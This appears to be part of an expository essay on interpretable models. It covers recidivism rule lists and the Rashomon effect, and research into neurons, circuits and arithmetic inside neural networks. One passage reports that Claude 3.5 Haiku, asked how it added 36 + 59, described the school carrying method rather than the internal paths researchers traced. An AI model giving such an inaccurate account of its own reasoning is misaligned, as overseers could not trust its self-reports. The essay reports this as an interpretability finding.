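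A formula can also be rearranged and compared with results that played no part in the search. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Boundary Equations for Wave Breaking using Machine Learning*, searched detailed simulations for a rule that says where a wave is breaking. They found

$$\frac{\eta_x u_x}{f_p}>2.5,$$

where $\eta_x$ is the slope of the water surface, $u_x$ is how quickly the water's horizontal speed changes along the wave, and $f_p$ is the main frequency. In the simplest theory of waves, $u_x$ is about $2\pi f_p\eta_x$. Substituting this gives $\eta_x^2>2.5/(2\pi)$, so a wave breaks when its slope exceeds 0.63. Stokes had derived a limit of 0.58 in the nineteenth century for the steepest wave that can travel without changing shape. The agreement is fairly close given the crude substitution, and the rule also separated breaking from non-breaking waves in 149 simulations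 that another group had made with a different method.

Tests on new kinds of data are the most informative because they can show whether a formula depends on the circumstances in which it was found. *Discovering How Ice Crystals Grow Using Neural ODE's and Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a formula for the growth of single ice crystals levitated in a laboratory chamber. The formula also worked for populations of crystals in a different cloud chamber. A comparable test of the rogue-wave equation would use data from other instruments, and could show whether $-\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ comes from the sea or from the buoys.

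## Predicting who will be arrested again

The equations for rogue waves and cloud cover are readable, but they predicted less accurately than the best networks. Some problems have hardly any trade-off between readability and accuracy. Short rules predict whether a defendant will be arrested again about as well as much more complicated models, although nobody thinks a simple law governs arrests.

### The COMPAS score

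Many American courts use COMPAS, a commercial program made by Northpointe (now equivant), to estimate the risk that a defendant will offend again. Defendants answer a long questionnaire, with questions such as whether a parent ever went to prison and how often they moved house in the past year. The program then gives a score from 1 to 10, which the company labels low (1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) or high (8 to 10). According to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), COMPAS has assessed over a million people since 1998. It is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret, so outsiders can't tell how complicated it is.

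Most research on COMPAS uses data that ProPublica reporters collected in Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how they obtained the scores of everyone assessed there in 2013 and 2014 and matched them to court records by name and date of birth. Their main test covered 7,214 people who were scored before trial and had at least two years of records. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but ignored traffic tickets and some other minor violations.

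By this definition 3,251 people, or 45 per cent, reoffended. A prediction that nobody would be arrested again would therefore be right for the other 55 per cent. If medium and high scores count as predictions of a new arrest, COMPAS was right about 4,716 people, or 65.4 per cent.

The outcome data are imperfect. In a sample of 400 cases, the reporters found that nearly 4 per cent had been matched to the wrong criminal record. An arrest also isn't the same as a crime, and Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing* points out that such data cover only people who are caught.

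### A readable model that isn't an equation

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, looked for rule lists, in which the first rule that applies to a person decides the prediction. Their program, CORELS, produced this list from the Florida data:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior convictions, predict a new arrest.
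3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior convictions, predict a new arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no new arrest.

The list of rules predicts a new arrest for a man of 19 with a clean record, but not for a woman of 40 with three convictions. Anyone can apply it in a few seconds without a calculator. The model consists only of these rules, so it needs no further interpretation.

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

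$$\text{error rate}+0.005\times\text{number of rules}.$$

With 6,217 people in the training data, an extra rule is worth including only if it removes more than about 31 mistakes. CORELS builds its lists from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18 to 20". There are about 1.8 million ways to choose three of them in order, and each further rule multiplies that number by more than a hundred. CORELS avoids checking most of these lists by calculating the lowest value that any extension of a partial list could reach. If that is no better than the best complete list so far, the program discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. When no partial lists remain, the best list found is provably optimal for the training data among all lists built from those conditions.

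Angelino and colleagues repeated the search ten times, keeping a different tenth of the data for testing each time. The rule lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0 per cent on the same people. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, showed no statistically significant advantage.

Sex turned out to be unnecessary. When CORELS could use only age and prior convictions, it found the same list all ten times: predict a new arrest for anyone with more than three convictions, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, confirmed the result with a formula in the same two variables:

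$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P}=b_0+b_1\times\text{age}+b_2\times\text{convictions}.$$

Here $P$ is the probability of a new arrest, and the three constants come from the data. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* reports that this model was almost exactly as accurate as COMPAS, which scored 65.4 per cent, and that a version with seven variables scored 66.6 per cent. A blog post, ephorie's *Recidivism*, reaches about the same accuracy with one rule, which predicts a new arrest for anyone with more than two priors.

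| Model | Facts used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Predict no new arrest for anyone | 0 | 54.9% |
| More than two priors | 1 | 65.7% |
| CORELS rule list | 3 | 66.5% |
| Formula with seven variables | 7 | 66.6% |
| COMPAS | not public | 65.4–66.0% |

(The models were tested on different subsets of the data, so the table can't rank them.)

Dressel and Farid contrasted their two variables with the 137 that they said COMPAS uses. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant called this highly misleading because most of the 137 items describe a person's needs and aren't used in the risk score. If equivant is right, COMPAS may itself be a fairly simple formula, and matching it is little evidence about complicated models. The two-variable model also matched random forests and the other methods, which is better evidence because those methods can represent very complicated functions.

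Models with similar accuracy can also differ in ways that matter. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, point out that only 11 per cent of the Florida defendants they studied were arrested again for a violent crime. COMPAS predicted this with 89 per cent accuracy, but a model that predicted no such arrest for anyone would be just as accurate. In two data sets from elsewhere, they added ten facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, to a formula like Dressel and Farid's. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it became better at ranking people by risk, which matters to an agency that can supervise only some of them. This is a good argument for recording more facts but not for using a complicated model, because the formula was still a weighted sum.

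### When two models are too close to call

Suppose that a model is right about 67 per cent of 1,000 test cases. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that figure, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.67\times0.33}{1000}}\approx0.015,$$

or 1.5 percentage points. The ten tests of CORELS had 692 people each, for which the same calculation gives 1.8 points. This is also how much the rule lists' accuracy varied from test to test, so chance alone could explain the variation.

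Comparing two models on the same cases is more precise, because the cases on which they agree cancel out. Suppose they disagree on 100 of the 1,000. Since the answer is either yes or no, exactly one model is right in each of those 100 cases. If the models are equally good, each disagreement is like a coin toss, and one model typically leads by about $\sqrt{100}=10$ cases, or 1 percentage point. Chance could therefore easily produce a split of 55 to 45. A real difference becomes likely only at about 60 to 40, a lead of 2 points.

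CORELS was more accurate than COMPAS by half a percentage point. If the two disagreed on one case in ten, establishing a lead that small would take about 16,000 test cases, more than twice as many as the Florida data contain. A difference too small to detect may still exist, and among a million defendants, half a point would mean 5,000 more mistakes.

### The Rashomon argument

In the film *Rashomon* (1950), four characters give entirely different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed the name in 2001 for data that many different models fit about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use this effect to explain why simple models often do so well. They define the Rashomon set as every model $f$ in some class for which

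$$\text{error}(f)\le\text{error of the best model}+\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is a tolerance that the user chooses. With $\theta=0.01$, the set contains every model whose error rate on the training data is within one percentage point of the lowest.

The argument is that noise makes many models nearly equal in accuracy, so the Rashomon set is large. A large set is more likely to include a simple model. If it does, choosing that model lowers accuracy on the training data by at most $\theta$, and simple models tend to do about as well on new data as on training data.

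The middle step is easiest to see if the simple models are spread among the complicated ones at random. If a share $r$ of all models is in the Rashomon set and there are $k$ simple models, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is about

$$1-(1-r)^k.$$

If there are 500 simple models and 1 per cent of all models are in the set, the chance that at least one simple model is in the set is 99.3 per cent. If only one model in a million is in the set, the chance falls to 0.05 per cent.

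Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models aren't a random sample. They therefore prove a second version, which makes three assumptions:

- The loss is smooth, so a small change to a model changes its measured error only slightly.
- Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it.
- The Rashomon set is large enough to contain whole neighbourhoods of models, and not just isolated ones.

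Under these assumptions, each separate neighbourhood in the set contains at least one simple model. This result depends mostly on the assumption about closeness. A staircase with ten levels can stay within 0.05 of any smooth curve that runs between 0 and 1, but a curve with many bends needs many steps, so the staircase is no longer simple.

Semenova and colleagues say that most of these conditions are hard to verify, and suggest looking for an indirect sign instead. If several very different methods predict about equally well, the Rashomon set may be large, and it is worth searching for a simple model. The Florida data clearly show this sign, but the theorem isn't needed in this case because CORELS found a simple model directly.

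### How noise enlarges the set

Noise shrinks the differences between models. Suppose that each recorded outcome has a probability $\rho$ of being flipped from yes to no or from no to yes. A model with error rate $e$ then has an expected error rate of

$$e+\rho(1-2e).$$

If a fifth of the outcomes are flipped, one model's error rate rises from 10 per cent to 26 per cent, and a second model's rises from 14 per cent to 28.4 per cent. The gap between them falls from 4 points to 2.4, so with a tolerance of 3 points the second model now belongs to the Rashomon set.

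*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a longer route that includes the model builder's choices.

1. Noise makes a model's mistakes more variable. For an error rate $e$ the variance is $e(1-e)$, which rises from 0.09 to 0.19 when the error rate rises from 10 to 26 per cent.
2. Higher variance makes accuracy on the training data a worse guide to accuracy on new data.
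3. Analysts notice this when they test on data kept out of training, and they switch to a simpler class of models.
4. A larger share of the models in that simpler class is nearly as good as the best one, so there may be an even simpler model that does just as well.

They tested the third step by adding noise to four real data sets and choosing the depth of a decision tree by its performance on unseen cases. The chosen trees became shallower as the noise increased. For the fourth step, they measured the share of good models in 19 data sets and found that it fell as the models became more complex, because complexity adds bad models faster than good ones. Adding noise to 12 data sets also increased the average number of good trees. Even without added noise, the noisier data sets, including the Florida data, had more good trees.

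Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The argument also depends on the amount of data, because more data can compensate for noise, as it can when a program searches for a true formula. A simple rule that is as accurate as a random forest on data from 7,000 people might be less accurate than the forest on data from seven million.

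But the recorded facts limit a model's accuracy, and more data of the same kind can't remove that limit. Suppose 100 people have the same age, sex and criminal record, and 33 of them are arrested again. A model given only these facts must make the same prediction for all 100, so it can't be right about more than 67. Farid suggests in Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* that there may be no more signal to find, because extra data didn't raise accuracy above about 65 per cent. This result doesn't prove that, and recording other facts could still raise the limit.

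### Does accuracy require complexity?

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the paper that named the Rashomon effect, Breiman wrote that "accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." He called this conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma.

In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) replies that the Rashomon effect undermines the Occam dilemma. If many models are nearly as good as the best, some of them are probably simple. Rudin suggests that Breiman missed this because the simple models of the time were poor. A linear model has to make risk rise or fall at a constant rate with age, whereas the risk of a new arrest falls and then levels off. Breiman's own method built decision trees one split at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree, a search that computers of the 1980s could hardly have done.

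Part of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as simple. Rudin includes any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, such as an optimised decision tree or a generalised additive model with one curve per input. Breiman was right that linear models often predict less accurately than complicated ones, but this is compatible with Rudin's claim, which covers more than linear models.

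Evidence for Rudin's side dates back to 2001. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at Fair Isaac, replied to Breiman that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman considered this an exception. When Rudin worked on predicting fires and explosions under New York's manholes, complicated methods also did no better than a weighted sum. The readable model also let engineers spot errors in the data.

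Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. A picture of a chair always contains a chair, so the label isn't random once the picture is known, and the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. The argument therefore gives no reason to expect a simple model for recognising images or producing language, where very complex networks perform best.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested the claim on much richer data than the Florida data. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues described it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). They gave 160 teams nearly 13,000 variables on about 4,200 American families, from the child's birth to age nine. The teams predicted six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The best predictions explained about 20 per cent of the variation in grades and in material hardship,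 and only about 5 per cent in the other four outcomes. These predictions were only slightly better than those of a model with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the birth, and an earlier measurement of the outcome or something close to it.

The size of the errors also depended much more on which family the teams were predicting than on which method they used, as one would expect if every team lacked the same facts. But the teams could train on only about half of the families, which is very little data for a method that must sort through thousands of variables. The result is strong evidence about data sets of that size, but weaker evidence about life outcomes in general.

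Large pretrained models for tables are a harder test of Rudin's claim that neural networks "haven't made a dent" on many noisy problems because they can't. The best-known is TabPFN, which Hollmann, Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022 and improved in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (2025). It is a transformer trained on many millions of artificial tables. To make a prediction on a new table, it takes the training rows and the row to be predicted as input, without changing its parameters. On standard collections of tables with up to 10,000 rows, the 2025 version beat carefully tuned older methods on average, including CatBoost, which combines many decision trees. TabPFN-2.5, released in November 2025, handles up to 50,000 rows.

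So a more complicated model can improve predictions from ordinary tables, and the claim that fancy methods all perform equally well on them is too strong. But the size of the improvement is easy to misread, because the main comparison rescales the results on each table so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0. On the Florida data, a method with 66.5 per cent accuracy would get 1 and one with 66.0 per cent would get 0 if all the others fell in between. An average over many tables also mixes noisy problems with clean ones. If the Rashomon argument is right, most of the improvement should come from the clean ones. Testing this would require comparing TabPFN with optimised rule lists or trees on noisy tables alone.

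### Many rules and no law

When a short rule predicts arrests as well as anything else, that shows how much the available data can support, not that arrests follow a short rule. Three of the rules above have nearly the same accuracy but make different predictions for individual people.

| Person | Three facts (CORELS) | Age and convictions (CORELS) | More than two priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 19, no convictions | New arrest | No new arrest | No new arrest |
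| Woman of 24, two convictions | No new arrest | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Man of 50, three convictions | No new arrest | No new arrest | New arrest |

Each person is high-risk under exactly one rule, and a court would have no reason based on accuracy to prefer that rule to the other two. There are many more candidates, and *Shapley variable importance cloud for interpretable machine learning* describes 350 nearly optimal formulas for the same Florida data, all built from the same six yes/no facts. The researchers also set some details of the rules. Angelino and colleagues divided age into bands such as 18–20 and 21–22 before the search began, so CORELS could not have put a boundary at 19.

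A readable rule makes it easier to see where a pattern comes from. ProPublica found that, among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS gave medium or high scores to 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. The CORELS lists produce a similar gap, although they don't use race. Angelino and colleagues say this is likely because the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had longer records, averaging 4.4 past crimes against 2.6 for white defendants. Explaining the gap doesn't make either model fair, but people can argue about a rule's fairness more easily when they can read it.

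None of these rules identifies a cause. Rudin notes that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them. Policing may explain part of the connection, since people who live where the police make more arrests will tend to have longer records and more new arrests, even if they commit no more crimes than others. If a court erased a man's old convictions from the database, the rules could move him from high risk to low risk even if his behavior stayed the same. By contrast, halving one of the masses in Newton's law of gravity would actually halve the force.

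## Recognising images and producing language

Deep networks are far better than any short rule at recognising images and producing language, and nobody has found a formula for either task. Noise helps explain why short rules predict arrests so well, but photographs contain little noise.

We have good reasons not to expect a simple equation for recognising images. A typical image network takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, which makes 150,528 inputs. The redness of one pixel means almost nothing by itself, unlike a mass or a distance in Newton's law of gravity. Moving the camera slightly changes nearly all the inputs without changing the correct answer. A formula would first have to build useful quantities, such as edges, fur and ears, from the pixels.

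The categories also come from history and use. "Dog" covers both chihuahuas and Great Danes because people bred them from the same ancestors, and "crane" covers a machine because it reminded someone of the bird. Language has many exceptions, such as "went" for the past tense of "go", and a formula would have to account for each one. Images do have one helpful symmetry, since a dog is still a dog wherever it appears in the picture. Designers build this symmetry into many image networks, which reduces the number of parameters but doesn't specify what a dog looks like. A short formula could still exist, but most of the usual reasons to expect one don't apply.

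### Networks as complicated as their subject

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students understand those lines. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can explain how it tells a cat from a dog.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that a network's weights are hard to compress because the world is hard to compress. A player can avoid ever losing at tic-tac-toe by following three rules, although 255,168 different games are possible. People have tried for centuries to reduce Go to rules and have largely failed, because any small set of rules leaves out others that still matter. Everyday knowledge is even harder to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that they are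 red in a famous song, and none of these facts follows from the others. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, nobody could easily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and even the compressed networks were unreadable.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a similar argument about language models in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind is about a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, engineers could presumably build a far smaller one that did the same job. A summary of only the main patterns also leaves out the rare cases, where a system's behaviour is most likely to be dangerous.

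Both arguments are persuasive about whole networks but weaker about their parts, since a reader can understand a single entry in an encyclopaedia that is too large to summarise in a paragraph. Hendrycks and Hiscott reply that attempts to explain the parts have a poor record too. In 2023, for example, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the neurons that a 70-billion-parameter model used for one task, and their explanation worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. The case for understandable parts therefore depends on how well particular explanations do when tested.

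### Curve detectors rebuilt by hand

One of the best early examples comes from InceptionV1, an image network that Google introduced in 2014. Ten neurons in one of its layers respond to curved edges, each at a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (2020) describes several tests of this. In one, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to them, and the neuron's strongest responses were to the images of curves. In another, simple drawings of curves raised the neurons' responses up to 24 standard deviations above their average.

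Weak responses were harder to interpret. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for only about 55 per cent of that neuron's average output. Some of the rest came from curves too faint for Cammarata to notice, but some may have been noise.

In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues then traced the neurons' weights back towards the pixels. The first layers detect fine stripes, later layers combine the stripes into lines, and a curve neuron adds up the lines tangent to its curve at each point. To test this account, they wrote a short program that filled in the weights of a new network from scratch. Its artificial curve neurons responded much like the originals across a range of curve sizes and orientations, but handled colour and texture less well.

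The rebuilt part of InceptionV1 has about 50,000 parameters, compared with ten in the smallest network that ARC explained. Symmetry makes it manageable, because the ten detectors are rotated copies of one design and explaining one nearly explains the rest. But this part holds less than 1 per cent of InceptionV1's parameters, and recognising a curve is much simpler than recognising a dog.

### More concepts than neurons

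Other neurons in InceptionV1 each responded to things that seemed unrelated. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied a possible explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*: a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving them overlapping patterns of activity.

Their small test network has to squeeze a list of features $x$ into fewer numbers and then recover it:

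$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}Wx+b).$$

Here $W$ compresses the features, $W^T$ (the same table of weights with its rows and columns swapped) approximately reconstructs them, and $b$ is a bias. In one experiment, the network had to represent five features with only two numbers. It kept only the two most important features when features were often present, but when they were rare it kept all five by giving each its own direction in the plane.

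Suppose the five directions are spaced 72 degrees apart, each arrow has length one, and the bias is −0.31. The network then recovers the following values.

| Features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a feature occurs alone, the network reproduces it clearly, because the bias and the ReLU remove the small overlaps with its neighbours. When features 1 and 3 occur together, the network outputs only feature 2, which is absent. If each feature independently appears in 1 per cent of inputs, two or more appear together in about one input in 1,000, so such mistakes add little to the network's average error.

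If large networks work like this, a list of what each neuron responds to would be a jumble. Early evidence from language models suggested this. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4's short explanations of 307,000 neurons in GPT-2 captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of them, or 1.7 per cent. The paper also distinguishes superposition from mixed neurons, which respond to several unrelated things and which superposition may or may not explain.

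Many researchers therefore turned to the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's activity as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, in the hope that each item means one thing. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors at orientations the known neurons didn't cover, and to split some mixed neurons into cleaner parts. They have been less successful in practice. According to Hendrycks and Hiscott, Google DeepMind gave them lower priority in March 2025, after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

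### Removing most of the connections

One way to make a network easier to interpret is to train it to have few connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained small transformers on computer code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of the network as they could without spoiling its answers, and what remained was the circuit for that task. The circuits were on average about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. Deleting only the circuit severely damaged the network's performance on the task, which showed that the network depended on it.

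In one task, the network has to close quoted text in a program with the same kind of mark that opened it, and people can easily follow the mechanism it uses. One neuron is active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention step uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it determines which mark comes next.

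*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) later examined weights one at a time. It finds that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary networks. These weights are an exception to the rule that single weights mean nothing on their own.

OpenAI's researchers estimated that a sparse network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of equal ability. They also trained sparse networks alongside existing ordinary ones, with simple translations between the two at every layer. This approach might one day make large models easier to understand. So far, the clearest circuits are for small tasks in small networks designed to be readable.

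### The return to single neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that the field gave up on ordinary neurons too early. Cammarata helped find the circuit that first suggested superposition, but now thinks it was misread. In that circuit, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over unrelated dog neurons. No later part of the network reads the combination of dog neurons, so nothing suggests that the car was stored there.

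Cammarata attributes InceptionV1's mixed neurons mostly to its design. After some ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none. In smaller versions of the network, neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, without picking up unrelated ones. This account doesn't easily explain Gorton's results, which come from the early layers, because it mainly concerns the late ones.

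A neuron's activity in the language model Qwen3-32B can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These figures depend on what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from one concept to the next, but a stricter judge might count two jobs. Cammarata also warns against relying on any single score.

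Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea more formally on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks called experts. When they switched off the least active 92.2 per cent of expert neurons at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Simulating the neuron's strong activity from its description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from removing it. This is impressive for a few lines of English, though it covers only strong activity.

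*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss to 23 models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. But the number of neurons needed rose with model size in every family of ordinary (dense) models, so a person would have more to read in a larger model.

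| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Reading the 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second. The reader would then know what each neuron does, but still not how the neurons work together.

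Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons do to the model's output rather than what makes them fire. Each neuron adds one fixed pattern to the model's running state, scaled by how active the neuron is. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, since the program is called John the Ripper. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

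They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be possible to interpret. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, the same two researchers picked out neurons that detect harmful text. These neurons did better than a keyword search, though usually worse than classifiers trained for the task.

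Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features.

These results suggest that Hendrycks and Hiscott were too pessimistic about readable parts. The results don't resolve the objection about whole models, and some of the people closest to the work have narrowed their aims. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a full account of how models work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has moved towards research that could help safety work within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

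### Three accounts of how language models add

Addition is a useful test because its target function is trivial, like that of ARC's networks. Researchers have proposed three accounts of how language models add numbers.

Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark described a trigonometric one in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100. Inside these models, a number $a$ corresponds roughly to nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a cosine and a sine,

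$$\cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\qquad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T},$$

for each of the periods $T=2$, 5, 10 and 100. This is a helix, a set of circles that also climbs steadily as the number grows. They replaced the models' internal activity with the closest helix, and the models still gave many of the right answers. They conclude that the models add by turning the circles, as in the Clock method for modular addition. But they didn't work out how the layers combine the helix for $a$ with the helix for $b$.

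In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They found a small set of neurons that each follow a simple rule of thumb. One neuron might fire when an input falls within a certain range, another when the answer leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number, and each makes the matching answers more likely. No single neuron is reliable, but many together usually favour the right number. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics".

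Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces the sum 36 + 59 through Claude 3.5 Haiku. One path estimates that the answer is near 92. Another handles the last digits, and contains a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives an answer ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one, not the two paths they had found.

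The accounts agree on more than their titles suggest. On the circle with period 10, 36 is six tenths of the way round and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, ending at the position of 5. On the circle with period 100, they make 0.95 of a turn, and a small error there would still give an answer near 95 but leave the last digit uncertain. The two circles therefore carry much the same information as Anthropic's two paths. A neuron that fires for answers ending in 5 is active around one point on the first circle, and a neuron that fires for answers between 90 and 99 is active along a short arc of the second. The network could build the rotation from Nikankin and colleagues' rules of thumb, much as the Pizza method builds an integral from thin slices, each supplied by a ReLU unit.

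This reconciliation is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is right. A stored answer for "6 plus 9" is a small table, and a network that multiplied cosines wouldn't need one. The studies also used different models, although the first two both included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Anthropic traced the sum through a more readable substitute that only approximates Claude.

The learned function isn't quite addition either. GPT-J got only about 80 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's sums right.

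### Replacing layers with formulas

Symbolic distillation can describe such errors. Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, present software that fits formulas to any part of a network and can then put the formulas in the part's place. They asked a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to add and multiply three-digit numbers, count the ones in a string of digits, and convert temperatures. They then searched for formulas that match its answers. Except for counting, the correct formula was on the accuracy-complexity front, but the program's standard rule for balancing accuracy against length preferred a different one. For multiplication it chose

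$$x_1\left(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\right).$$

For 200 × 300, this formula gives 60,010, which is nearly right. Tan and colleagues interpret the extra terms as signs of systematic errors in the model, but this one may reflect the search more than the model, which is unlikely to calculate a sine when it multiplies two numbers. When the first number is 132 or 223, the denominator is almost zero and the formula is badly wrong, so the search was probably fitting a few answers that were far off.

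Tan and colleagues also replaced whole layers of a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with formulas. The model has 28 blocks, each with an attention layer and an ordinary layer of neurons, and they replaced only ordinary layers. Each of these takes in 1,536 numbers and puts out 1,536, which is far too many for a formula search. They therefore compressed the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8, and fitted one formula to each of the 8.

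They measured the damage using perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the model's average loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Judging by their figures, the original model's perplexity was about 11. Replacing the least important layer raised it by 0.44 and made the model 2.4 per cent faster. Replacing four layers raised it by up to 3 points, equivalent to an increase of about 10 per cent in loss, and made the model 9.8 per cent faster.

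Most of the loss came from the compression. When Tan and colleagues compressed the input and output but kept the original layer in between, the model did about as badly as with the formulas, or slightly worse. Short formulas can apparently imitate the small part of a layer's work that survives compression to 32 numbers. But the result covers at most a quarter of the layers of one kind, chosen because the model could most easily do without them. The 32 numbers also have no names, so a reader learns little from the formulas, although they save computation.

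The edge function in the graph networks for gravity had a separate role. Tan and colleagues point out that a network without such a design may spread one relationship over many parts, so that a formula for any single part describes only a fragment of the relationship.

### Networks made of readable curves

A different approach is to build networks out of pieces that look like formulas from the start. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network, or KAN, which Ziming Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, every connection has a learned curve instead of a single weight, and the units only add. For example, such a network can multiply two numbers with nothing but sums and squares:

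$$xy=\tfrac12\left[(x+y)^2-(x^2+y^2)\right].$$

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network can multiply two numbers using only sums and squares, because xy is half of (x + y)² − (x² + y²). For 3 and 5, this is half of 64 − 34, which is 15. A person who looks at the network's trained curves may recognise them as parabolas and write down the formula. The network is named after a theorem by Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, which guarantees that sums and curves of one variable can express any continuous function of several variables on a bounded range. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the curves are smooth enough to recognise.

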